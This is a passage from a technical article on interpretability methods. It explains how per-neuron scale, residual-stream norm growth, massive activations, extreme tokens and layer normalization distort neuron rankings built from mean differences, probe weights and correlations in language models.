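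This matters most when the label applies to a whole text, such as its language or source. If the label changes within each text, as with the past tense, anything that raises the neuron's activation throughout a text raises both class means, and much of the effect cancels in their difference.

Averaging each neuron's activation over a text, as Gurnee and colleagues did for whole-text concepts, gives the correct number of data points, 32 instead of 3,200. But they note that the average doesn't show whether a neuron responds to French nouns or French verbs.

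Repeated words cause a similar problem across texts. Antverg and Belinkov gave each distinct word a random label and checked whether probes could learn them. One of their two classifiers tended to memorize which word had which label. This helped it most on parts of speech, where pronouns and other closed classes contain few distinct words. A thousand pronoun tokens may include only a couple of dozen distinct words, so a neuron that happens to have high activations for "it" and "they" could look like a pronoun neuron.

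### Rankings pooled over layers

Gurnee and colleagues probed each layer separately, and Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons separately within layers 2, 7 and 12. A researcher who wants the best neurons in the whole model might instead rank neurons from all layers together. If that ranking uses raw mean differences, it will favour late layers in most current models, because the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth.

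Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm (length) of the residual vector in GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or a factor of 4.9 in total. They left out the first token, whose norm grows very differently. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) report growth in six other models. The factors below cover different ranges of layers, so they are not a fair comparison of the models.

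| Model | Growth in norm over the layers measured | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 4.9 times | Heimersheim and Turner |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | Dhor and Chen |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | Dhor and Chen |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | Dhor and Chen |
| GPT-J | 3.1 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | 8.8 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | 3.7 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

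If every coordinate's spread grew along with the norm in GPT2-XL, a within-class standard deviation of 0.5 at layer 5 would become 2.4 at layer 41. A mean difference of 1 would then give an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 5 but only 0.61 at layer 41, even though the raw score would be the same. The growth may not be that even, since a few very large coordinates can account for much of a vector's norm.

The norm does not always increase. Heimersheim and Turner saw it fall in parts of some models from EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found extreme growth in the norm in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Raw scores are no safer to compare between models than between layers. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*,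 the norms in GPT-J and Pythia are 4.8 to 20.1 times larger than in Llama at each layer studied.

How the stream's variance changes with depth depends on where the model applies normalization. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared three designs in *Peri-LN*. Post-LN models, such as BERT, normalize the stream after each addition, which keeps its variance roughly constant. Pre-LN models, such as Llama 3, normalize only what each layer reads, and the variance grows exponentially. Peri-LN models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, normalize both what a layer reads and what it adds, and the variance grows about linearly. The small factor for Gemma-2-2B in the table fits this pattern. A pooled ranking of coordinates should therefore be much less biased toward late layers in BERT than in Llama 3.

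Exponential growth in Pre-LN models seems to result from training. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves that in an untrained Pre-LN model, the expected squared norm after $l$ layers lies between $(1+\frac{l}{2})d$ and $(1+\frac{3l}{2})d$, so it grows linearly. For a trained model, *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives an upper bound that is exponential in the number of layers, at a rate that depends on weight decay. An upper bound doesn't show that the growth is actually exponential, so the evidence for that comes from measurements.

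*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests a reason. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the sum has an expected squared length of $L$, so the next layer has to write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite that sum. Regularization keeps the weights small, so the paper suggests that the learned gains of the normalization at each block's input produce these larger outputs.

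If that is right, pooling MLP neurons across layers is risky too. Their inputs are normalized, so growth in the residual stream doesn't directly affect them, but a larger gain would increase their activations. Heimersheim and Turner found that the share of MLP neurons with a positive input to the nonlinearity rises steeply between layers 5 and 20 of GPT2-XL. Ranking neurons within each layer avoids these differences. Another option is to divide each score by the neuron's standard deviation.

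### Weights of regularized probes

Some researchers train a linear classifier on all the neurons at once and rank them by the absolute size of their weights. Scale affects this ranking as well. If a neuron's activations become ten times smaller, its weight must become ten times larger to give the same prediction, and most of these classifiers penalize large weights. Fan and colleagues tested an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of their squares, and elastic net, which combines the two. They set each coefficient to 0.01.

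If a neuron has an AUROC of 0.92 and a mean difference of 1, a copy scaled down to a tenth of its size has the same AUROC but a mean difference of 0.1. To raise the classifier's log-odds by 2 between the class means, the original needs a weight of 2 and the copy needs a weight of 20. The L1 penalty is then 0.02 for the original and 0.2 for the copy, while the L2 penalty is 0.04 for the original and 4 for the copy. If the classifier's loss is an average over tokens, an L2 probe would never give the copy a weight of 20, because random guessing on balanced classes has an average loss of just 0.69 per token. Fan and colleagues write the loss as a sum over tokens, in which case the same penalty matters less as the dataset grows.

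With a strong penalty, a regularized probe comes close to the raw ranking. When all weights are zero and the intercept matches the share of positives, the gradient of the average loss with respect to a neuron's weight is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (p - y_t)\,x_t = -\,p(1-p)\,D .$$

All of an L1 probe's weights stay at zero until the penalty coefficient falls below the largest $p(1-p)|D|$, so the first neuron it selects is the one with the largest absolute mean difference, $|D|$. Under a very strong L2 penalty, all weights are approximately proportional to $D$.

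Without a penalty, the bias instead favors neurons with small activations. For a single neuron with bell-shaped classes, the best weight is $D/w^2$, which is 4 for the ordinary neuron in the worked example and 0.0025 for the high-variance coordinate. Scaling a neuron down by ten then raises its weight tenfold and moves it up the ranking. So the ranking can depend on how strong a penalty the researcher chose.

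Fan and colleagues treat agreement between different methods as a sign that the neurons are informative. In one comparison on BERT, Probeless shared 66% of its top neurons with the elastic-net probe and 55% with the L1 probe. Some of the agreement could instead come from a common preference for large-scale neurons. This preference can't explain all of it, because the L2 probe is also sensitive to scale and its overlap with the other methods was at most 29%.

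Filtering by mean difference can also exclude a small-scale neuron before a researcher trains any probe. One of Gurnee and colleagues' methods provably finds the best $k$ neurons for a classifier. To save computing time, they ran it only on the neurons with the largest mean differences, so the guarantee doesn't cover the others.

### Does a larger scale mean more influence?

One reason to leave scale in the score is that later layers receive a neuron's actual values. If the concept shifts one coordinate by 4 and another by 1, and a later layer weights both equally, the first shift has four times the effect. Antverg and Belinkov argue that a ranking should be judged partly by whether the model uses the neurons it selects, and their raw ranking did better on that test than the two probe-based ones.

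But later layers rarely read two coordinates with equal weights. In a model with RMSNorm, the concept changes the input to MLP neuron $k$ by approximately

$$\sum_j \frac{W_{kj}\,g_j\,D_j}{R},$$

where $R$ is the token's root mean square size, assumed here to be the same in both classes. $D_j$ is only one factor in each term. A small gain $g_j$ or small reading weights $W_{kj}$ can offset a large difference, and a coordinate with a modest difference can have a strong effect if the layer amplifies it.

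In Llama and Qwen models, a gated MLP neuron's raw score can change without any change in what the model does. The neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which is a linear function of the input. Multiplying that factor's weights by 10 and dividing the neuron's output weights by 10 makes its mean difference ten times larger but leaves every prediction the same. Weight decay discourages extreme imbalances between these weights, but it doesn't make the scales of different neurons equal. To measure influence, a researcher would at least have to multiply an MLP neuron's mean difference by the length of its output weight vector, and a residual-stream coordinate's mean difference by the gain and the length of the column of weights that multiplies it.

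Normalization weakens the argument further for comparisons between layers. If the whole residual vector doubles, so does $R$, and the next layer's input stays the same. In GPT2-XL, a difference written at layer 5 and carried unchanged to layer 41 would keep its raw score, but its size after normalization would fall to about a fifth of what it was at layer 5. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats such imbalances between layers as a defect to correct.

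In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B and found that the residual stream grows rapidly with depth. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the model and recovers only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the computations of later layers much less than skipping an early one, although the late layers were just as important for the predicted output. A large raw difference in a late layer may therefore affect the next word without much affecting the layers in between.

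A coordinate's influence also doesn't justify a high score that comes from sampling noise, because in that case the concept has no effect on the coordinate. When the difference is real but weak, a layer that reads the high-variance coordinate receives a shift of 4 along with unrelated variation of about 40. The layer can use the shift only if other coordinates carry the same variation, which lets the layer subtract most of it. Scoring neurons one at a time can't detect this shared variation.

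## What extreme tokens do to correlation scores

The correlation score divides out a neuron's scale, so an outlier dimension does not score higher just because its activations are large. This is consistent with research on word-vector similarity, in which one large coordinate often dominates the correlation between two vectors, because that correlation is computed over coordinates and the neuron score is computed over tokens.

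### Correlation across coordinates and across tokens

*Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues, 2019) compares two words by the Pearson correlation between their vectors, treating the 300 coordinates as observations. Because a word vector's coordinates average close to zero, the result is almost identical to cosine similarity. A few very large coordinates can distort both measures. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, has such coordinates, and replacing its values with ranks raised agreement with human ratings of verb similarity from 28.3 to 34.3, where 100 is perfect. The coordinates of word2vec, another early set, are much closer to a bell curve, and using ranks made no significant difference there.

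The effect is stronger in transformers. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, and Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each term contributes. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounts for 99.6% of the expected similarity between two random tokens. When they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones.

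A neuron's correlation with a label doesn't depend on the other coordinates. Rescaling the neuron multiplies its mean difference and its standard deviation by the same factor, so the correlation stays the same. Dividing every value of XLNet's coordinate 667 by 100 would greatly change the cosine similarities but would not change the correlation ranking.

| | Similarity of two tokens | Correlation of a neuron with a label |
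| --- | --- | --- |
| The sum runs over | Coordinates | Tokens |
| A coordinate that is large on all tokens | Can dominate every comparison | Gains no advantage |
| A token with an extreme value | Affects only pairs that include it | Can dominate the neuron's score |

### Hiding a good detector

Suppose a neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the class means differ by 2, with 500 tokens per class. Its correlation with the label is about 0.71 and its AUROC is 0.92. Adding two tokens with an activation of 1,000 to each class barely changes the difference in means (1.99), but it raises the overall standard deviation from 1.4 to 63 and lowers the correlation to 0.016. The AUROC is still about 0.92 because the neuron separates the other 1,000 tokens as well as before.

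The same calculation works for any number of extreme tokens. If they make up a share $q$ of the data, occur equally often in both classes, and all lie $z$ ordinary standard deviations from the neuron's ordinary mean, the correlation becomes

$$r' = r\,\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+q z^2}} .$$

A token's influence on a correlation grows with the square of its distance from the mean, so a very small share of tokens can change the score if they are far enough away. The table shows how such tokens affect a correlation of 0.71.

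| Share of extreme tokens | 10 standard deviations away | 100 away | 1,000 away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 4,096 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

Massive activations are even more extreme. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B is about 2,557. If the same coordinate's other values had a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be about 8,500 standard deviations from their mean, and one such token in 4,096 would reduce a correlation of 0.71 to 0.005. Only a few residual-stream coordinates have values this large, so masking removes only a handful of candidates from the ranking.

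Extreme tokens may also distort correlation scores for MLP neurons in particular layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations in seven Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, some neurons in these blocks have two sets of input weights that point in nearly the same direction, so their activation grows roughly with the square of the input. Those neurons probably have extreme values on the same tokens as the residual stream.

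When there are few extreme tokens, what remains of the score depends on how they happen to be split between the classes. In the example, the correlation is 0.047 if three of the four spikes are in the positive class, but it has the wrong sign, at −0.016, if three are in the negative class.

### Promoting an irrelevant neuron

Extreme tokens can also raise a neuron's score, if they occur more often in one class. Take a neuron that has the value $v$ on a share $q$ of tokens and close to zero on the rest. Let $f$ be the share of those extreme tokens that have the concept, and $p$ the share of all tokens that have it. The mean difference is

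$$D = \frac{q\,v\,(f-p)}{p(1-p)} ,$$

and the standard deviation is $v\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ for positive $v$. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{f-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

If the classes are balanced and every extreme token is in the positive class, this reduces to $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Extreme tokens can affect scores for rarer concepts more, because the same number of extreme tokens makes up a larger share of a smaller positive class.

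| Extreme tokens, all in the positive class | Correlation with balanced classes | Correlation with 11% positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.95 |

Whether a correlation of 0.07 matters depends on the other neurons' correlations. On 1,000 independent tokens, the best of 16,384 unrelated neurons would reach about 0.13 by chance, so this neuron wouldn't stand out. On 100,000 tokens, the best chance correlation falls to about 0.013, and 0.07 could rank near the top if no neuron responds strongly to the concept. The neuron with a correlation of 0.33 in balanced classes is a more serious problem. It doesn't activate on 80% of the positive tokens and has an AUROC of only 0.60, yet it outranks a neuron whose activations are bell-shaped within each class, with a correlation of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.67.

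The value $v$ cancels, so a spike of 50 gives the same correlation as a spike of 5,000, provided that both are far above the neuron's ordinary values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the affected residual-stream coordinates spike together and in nearly fixed ratios. These coordinates should all have almost the same absolute correlation with any label, so a false detector at the top of the ranking tends to appear with several others that carry nearly the same signal. A sparse probe that selects five of them gets little more information than it would from one. Near-identical scores at the top of the ranking are a reason to look at the individual tokens.

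One token with an extreme activation can hide a neuron's correlation with a yes-or-no label, but it can hardly make an unrelated neuron look like a detector. In *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, Saccenti (2023) added one distant point to 100 observations of two unrelated variables and showed that the correlation climbs toward 1 as the point moves away. That point is extreme in both variables, whereas a yes-or-no label has no extreme values. With balanced classes, one token among 1,000 can therefore give an otherwise silent neuron a correlation of at most 0.03. The limit is much higher when the positive class is tiny, reaching 0.31 with 10 positives among 1,000 tokens.

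### How labels come to overlap with extreme tokens

Saccenti's explanation of outliers also applies to larger groups. He merged two sets of 100 observations in which two variables were almost uncorrelated (0.08 and 0.01). Both variables averaged about 3 higher in one set than in the other, and the merged data had a correlation of 0.76. Merging can also lower a correlation. When he combined two sets with correlations of 0.72 each, the result was only 0.20, because their means differed in a direction that worked against the correlation.

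The first tokens of texts are one such group. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between first tokens, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 between other tokens. If the concept is also more common at the first position, combining the two groups creates a correlation that neither has on its own.

Suppose every text in a dataset has 256 tokens and starts with a capitalized word, and 15% of all tokens have a capital. First tokens are 0.39% of the data, and all of them are positive. A coordinate that spikes on first tokens and is constant on all other tokens therefore has a correlation of 0.15 with the capitalization label, whether or not the spikes have anything to do with capitals.

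Labels for punctuation and common function words carry a similar risk, because some of those tokens also have massive activations. Gurnee and colleagues use separate labels for punctuation, determiners, auxiliaries and adpositions. They ranked MLP neurons in Pythia, so spikes may not have affected their results, but anyone who reuses the labels to rank residual-stream coordinates should check whether spikes affect the scores. Labels for titles and abstracts carry a smaller risk, because they select tokens near the start of a document.

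### Averaging over a text

Averaging a neuron's activation over a text shrinks a spike but doesn't remove it. A value of 1,000 on the first token adds 10 to the average of a 100-token text and 2 to the average of a 500-token text. The average becomes a measure of text length, so any concept whose texts are unusually short will appear to activate the neuron.

The resulting correlation can be very high, because every text has a spike. Suppose all positive texts have 100 tokens and all negative texts have 500. The averages then differ by 8. If the spike varies from text to text by 5.5%, as the largest one in LLaMA2-7B does, the correlation with the label is above 0.99. The AUROC is also close to 1, so switching to a rank-based score does not fix the problem.

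Gurnee and colleagues largely avoided this problem. The texts in their language and source-of-text datasets average 511 usable tokens out of a maximum of 512, so nearly all have the same length and a constant spike would cancel. For programming languages, they also skipped the first 50 tokens of each file to avoid licence notices, which also removed the first token.

Even when all the texts are the same length, the size of the spike varies between them. If a spike of 1,000 varies by 5.5%, the average over 511 tokens varies by about 0.11 for that reason alone. If the concept shifts the coordinate by 0.1 on every token, and the ordinary values are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between the text averages and a balanced label is about 0.41, compared with 0.97 without the spike.

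Short inputs make the effect larger. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trains some of its probes on averages over at most 64 tokens. A spike of 1,000 would add about 16 to the average of a 64-token text and 50 to that of a 20-token one. The paper also compares probes trained on the whole residual vector, on the vector without its first principal component (the direction in which the data vary most), and on that component alone. This comparison is also useful for ranking neurons, because if the spike's direction predicts the label by itself, text length or position is a likely reason.

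Other ways of reducing a text to one number also have weaknesses. Taking the maximum over tokens returns only the spike for every text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of mean pooling that scores each token first and then averages the scores. If the score is linear in the activations, this equals scoring the average activation, so the spike has the same effect. The paper also describes reading only the last token, which avoids the first position. However, the last token is often a full stop, which can have a massive activation in some models.

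### Dropping extreme tokens

The simplest remedy is to leave out the tokens known to spike. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, excludes activations from start markers, end markers and padding. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) follows the same rule but prepares its text differently, joining texts together and cutting the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. A sequence therefore usually starts in the middle of a text, with an ordinary word.

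An ordinary word in first position can spike just as a marker does. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary token first, between 98.4% and 99.9% produced massive activations, depending on the model. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions, so it is safer to drop the first position whatever token is there.

Dropping the first token loses little information. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector can't depend on later text. If it is a fixed start marker, its vector is identical in every text. Shi and colleagues found that even when the first word varies, its vector points in almost the same direction for all inputs after the layer where massive activations arise. In earlier layers the first token is still ordinary, so dropping it there loses one normal data point per text.

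Researchers should keep the start token in the input but leave its activations out of the correlation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) ran Gemma models without the start token. Massive activations disappeared in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, but persisted at a smaller size in Gemma 3. All of the Gemma models also became worse at predicting text, so a ranking made without the token would describe the model when it is performing poorly.

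Dropping the first position leaves any spikes on later tokens in place. In their paper on massive activations, Sun and colleagues found that adding a start marker didn't change which positions had massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, where one of those positions is the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, some of the massive activations moved to the marker. Dropping all punctuation and common function words would remove most of the remaining spikes, but also a large part of any text.

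A researcher could be more selective by dropping only the tokens whose cosine similarity with the first token is close to 1. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that sink tokens in the middle of a sequence have massive activations at the same coordinates as the start marker, and that their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Rotating such a token's vector toward that of a neighbouring ordinary token removed the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token's vector toward the start marker's produced them. It helps here that a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity. The researcher would need to repeat the check in each layer, especially in hybrid models, where Su and colleagues found that the token with the largest activation differs more often between adjacent layers.

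It is riskier to drop tokens just because a neuron's value on them is extreme. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens may be firing on athletes' names, and removing those tokens removes the evidence for what it does. Dropping tokens this way also means that each neuron's score comes from a different set of tokens.

Statisticians disagree about whether to remove or down-weight outliers when computing correlations. Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2013), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, recommend methods that do so, including the skipped correlation, which removes them. Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees (2012), in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, had objected that the skipped correlation misses true relationships and often reports false ones. They also argued that what counts as an outlier depends on biological context, which a purely statistical rule ignores.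 This second objection applies to neurons too, because the text explains the athlete neuron's large values, which would look like outliers without it.

One compromise is clipping, which replaces every value beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. Zhelezniak and colleagues and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* both mention it under the name winsorizing. In the masking example, clipping at the 99th percentile brings the correlation back to about 0.70. But if a neuron fires on only 0.5% of tokens and is zero otherwise, its 99th percentile is zero, so clipping there erases all its activity.

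### Matching the classes

In matching, the researcher pairs each positive token with a negative token at a similar position and of the same type, ideally the same word. Gurnee and colleagues did this in part. For verb tense, their negatives were also verbs. For compound words such as "social security", every sequence had 24 tokens and they read only the last one, so position was identical in both classes. Half of the intended negatives shared only the second word of the compound, and the other half shared only the first.

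Matching protects against false promotion because it gives the extreme tokens the same frequency in both classes, but it doesn't prevent masking. The correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.016 in a perfectly matched dataset, with two spikes in each class. To address both problems, a researcher has to drop the extreme tokens first and then match the remaining ones.

Matching by word also requires words that occur both with and without the concept. "Security" does, since it can follow "social" or some other word, but "they" is always a pronoun and a comma is always punctuation, so labels like these have no negative examples of the same type. A weaker alternative is to match only on position and frequency, or to calculate the correlation separately within groups of similar tokens and average the results. Within-group correlations prevent the merging effect that Saccenti described, but they are undefined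 for groups in which every token has the same label.

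## How layer normalization changes neuron scores

An extreme activation can also distort the scores of neurons that have no extreme values themselves, because layer normalization divides every coordinate of a token by the same number. One very large coordinate can largely determine that number.

### One divisor for every coordinate

Take a token with 4,096 residual-stream coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. RMSNorm divides them all by

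$$R = \sqrt{\frac{4095 \cdot 1^2 + 1000^2}{4096}} \approx 15.7 .$$

Before layer normalization applies the gain, the extreme coordinate becomes about 64 and each of the others shrinks to 0.064. On a token without the spike, $R$ is 1 and the other coordinates stay at 1.

| Extreme value | Divisor | An ordinary value of 1 becomes | The extreme value becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
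| 64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45 |
| 100 | 1.86 | 0.54 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 63.9 |
| 10,000 | 156 | 0.0064 | 64.0 |

The effect becomes large once the extreme value is about $\sqrt{d}$ (here 64) times the ordinary ones. An outlier dimension with a value of 20 would raise the divisor by only 5%, so massive activations cause most of the effect. The last column levels off because no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ after the division, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove.

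In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations average 2,557 and −1,507. Together they make the normalization divisor about 46, which shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. Sun and colleagues observed this effect with RMSNorm in LLaMA2-7B and with standard layer normalization in Phi-2. Standard layer normalization also subtracts the token's mean, which a spike can shift. If half of the ordinary coordinates are 1 and half are −1, a spike of 1,000 raises the mean to 0.24, and the ordinary coordinates become 0.048 and −0.080 after normalization.

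Normalization also makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical. Suppose two of the four massive activations in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state, 2,622 and 1,547, belong to one token, and the other two, 802 and 477, belong to another. After normalization, the values are 55.1 and 32.5 on the first token and 55.0 and 32.7 on the second. All the other coordinates are close to zero on both.

### False differences between classes

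Suppose a coordinate is 1 on every token, so it contains no information about any concept. Suppose also that the classes are balanced, and that another coordinate has a spike of 1,000 on 10% of the positive tokens and none of the negative ones. After normalization, the constant coordinate averages 0.906 on positive tokens and 1 on negative ones. Its correlation with the label is −0.23 and its AUROC is 0.45. Every other coordinate that was constant before normalization has the same correlation, apart from its sign.

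The same thing can happen without spikes if the classes differ in overall vector size. If a coordinate's value is unrelated to both the label and the divisor $R$, its mean difference after normalization is

$$D' = m\,(h_1 - h_0),$$

where $m$ is the coordinate's mean before normalization, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the averages of $1/R$ over tokens with and without the concept. Coordinates that average zero are safe. A constant offset cancels out of a raw mean difference, but after normalization it no longer does.

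For example, suppose a coordinate averages 20 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $R$ averages 2.0 on negative tokens and 2.1 on positive ones, varying by 5% within each class. The coordinate's correlation with the label is zero before normalization and about −0.42 after it. Its AUROC falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which looks as informative as 0.75.

Standardizing each neuron doesn't remove this distortion, which arises because layer normalization divides by a number that changes from token to token. Standardization subtracts one fixed number from all of a neuron's values and divides them by another. In the spike example, the constant coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.20 after normalization, so its standardized difference is about −0.46.

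Ranking a neuron's values across tokens doesn't remove the distortion from layer normalization, because the divisor $R$ varies between tokens and can change the order of the values. For example, if a neuron has a value of 2 on a token with $R = 4$ and a value of 1 on a token with $R = 1$, the normalized values are 0.5 and 1, so the second token now ranks higher. To undo the distortion, a researcher needs information about the rest of each token's vector.

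### Neurons that act through the divisor

Some neurons affect the model's output mainly by changing the divisor in layer normalization. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), raising the activation of one final-layer MLP neuron sharply increased the divisor of the last normalization. The order of the model's next-token predictions stayed largely the same, but the probabilities became more even. In some cases, however, a higher activation made the model more confident.

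*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that such neurons write almost entirely to directions that barely affect the output of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into next-token scores. They lengthen the vector without directly changing the scores. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the same neurons still had unusually large output weights in versions of GPT-2 without layer normalization, but intervening on them hardly changed the model's loss.

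These experiments show that one neuron can change the normalized value of every coordinate, but not how often this affects a neuron ranking. It could affect the ranking for a concept linked to the model's uncertainty, because these neurons might be more active in one class.

### When normalization helps

Normalization can also make scores more accurate. *FPTQuant* (2025) notes that the scale of an unnormalized residual stream can differ vastly between tokens. If one token's vector is double another's in every coordinate, dividing each vector by its own $R$ removes the difference. Shi and colleagues point out that RMSNorm without a gain changes a vector's length but not its direction.

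Normalization thus removes a distortion when all coordinates of a vector grow together, but creates one when a single coordinate grows and the rest stay the same. Both kinds of growth can occur at the same token, as in Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5-1.5B example, where the whole vector was large at the token with the peak.

Layer normalization also partly restores the correlation for the coordinate with the spike. Before normalization, a spike of 1,000 standard deviations on one token in 4,096 reduces a correlation of 0.71 to 0.045. After normalization, the spike is about 64 standard deviations from the mean, and the correlation is about 0.50.

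### Learned gains

After the division, layer normalization multiplies each neuron's value by a learned gain. The gain is the same for every token, so it acts like per-neuron scale and multiplies the raw mean difference without changing the strength of a correlation. A negative gain also reverses the sign of the correlation and the order of the neuron's values.

*BERT Busters* lists the gains in the last normalization of each layer of BERT-base. The gains of the model's two outlier dimensions are unusual in opposite ways.

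| Layer | Average gain | Gain of coordinate 308 | Gain of coordinate 381 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.343 | 0.404 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.615 | 0.360 |
| 9 | 0.831 | 1.618 | 0.262 |
| 11 | 0.817 | 1.671 | 0.185 |
| 12 | 0.633 | 0.273 | 0.536 |

If both coordinates had a difference of 0.5 before the gain in layer 11, their raw scores would be 0.84 and 0.09, and a coordinate with an average gain would score 0.41. Coordinate 308 has the largest gain of all 768 coordinates in layers 8 to 11, but a below-average gain in every other layer. In layer 1 it stands out because of its offset, −1.325, which does not affect a mean difference.

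*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* found a large gain at a different coordinate of BERT-base, 557. It is among the six largest gains in the first normalization of each of the first ten layers. Both results can be correct, because *BERT Busters* found that copies of BERT-base from different repositories have outliers at different coordinates.

Gains can account for a large part of an outlier's size. *Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The normalized outputs reached about −60, and the largest gains were at the same coordinates as the outliers. With 768 coordinates, dividing by the standard deviation can't by itself produce a magnitude above about 28, and the offsets were too small to explain the rest, so some gains must have been above 2. The outliers weakened when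 Wei and colleagues removed the gains.

There is also some experimental evidence that gains contribute to outliers. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) applied weight decay to the gains of a small OPT language model. The outliers became much smaller, and the model predicted text about as well as before.

Correlation scores don't depend on gains, which can also be a weakness. Puccetti and colleagues note that setting a coordinate's gain and offset to zero is equivalent to deleting the coordinate from the layer's output. A gain of 0.001 almost deletes a coordinate but doesn't change its correlation with the label.

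### Where to read the activations

A residual-stream coordinate can have different scores before layer normalization, after the division, and after the gain. Other distortions affect the scores of the MLP neurons that take the result as input.

| Reading point | Effect of scale on raw mean differences | Extreme values | Differences in token size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream before normalization | Full effect | Full size, but only in the affected coordinates | Remain when whole vectors differ in length |
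| After the division | High-variance coordinates still score higher | At most $\sqrt{d}$ | Removed for whole vectors, but spikes shrink the other coordinates |
| After the gain | Gains also change the scores | At most $\sqrt{d}$ times the gain, plus any offset | Same as after the division |
| MLP neurons | Depends on gains and input weights | Similar values on all tokens with massive activations | Spikes still affect every neuron |

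Dividing by $R$ leaves coordinates on different scales. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 40 and 0.5 and every token has the same $R$, the first standard deviation is still 80 times the second after division. Raw mean differences therefore have the per-neuron scale problem at every reading point.

Layer normalization's effect on an MLP neuron's score depends partly on how much weight the neuron gives to massive coordinates. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, ranging from 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. Massive coordinates were still larger than most others after normalization, but the MLP's input matrices gave them lower weights than nearly all other coordinates. The paper calls this "read-blindness".

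The term overstates the size of the effect in MLPs. The paper's score is $1/(1 + w)$, where $w$ is the coordinate's squared input weight as a share of the average. The paper scores each coordinate at the layer that reads it least, and the median scores for the four models are between 0.59 and 0.66. These scores correspond to squared weights of 52% to 69% of the average, so the MLP reads these coordinates less than others but still takes substantial input from them.

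In the example with 4,096 coordinates, if the squared weight on the extreme coordinate is 61% of the average, as in the Qwen3 model, that coordinate would typically contribute about 50 times an average weight to an MLP neuron's input. The other 4,095 coordinates together would contribute only about 4 times an average weight, if their weights have random signs. The neuron would therefore have nearly the same input on every token with that spike. If those tokens are more common in one class, many MLP neurons will show a class difference, and its size will depend on each neuron's weight on the extreme coordinate.

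Gated MLPs can amplify smaller differences in token size. If the concept's signal stays the same but unrelated coordinates make $R$ 10% larger, both factors of a gated neuron's activation may shrink by about 9%. Their product then shrinks by about 17% if the gate's nonlinearity is nearly linear in that range and the layer has no offsets.

### BERT and pre-norm models

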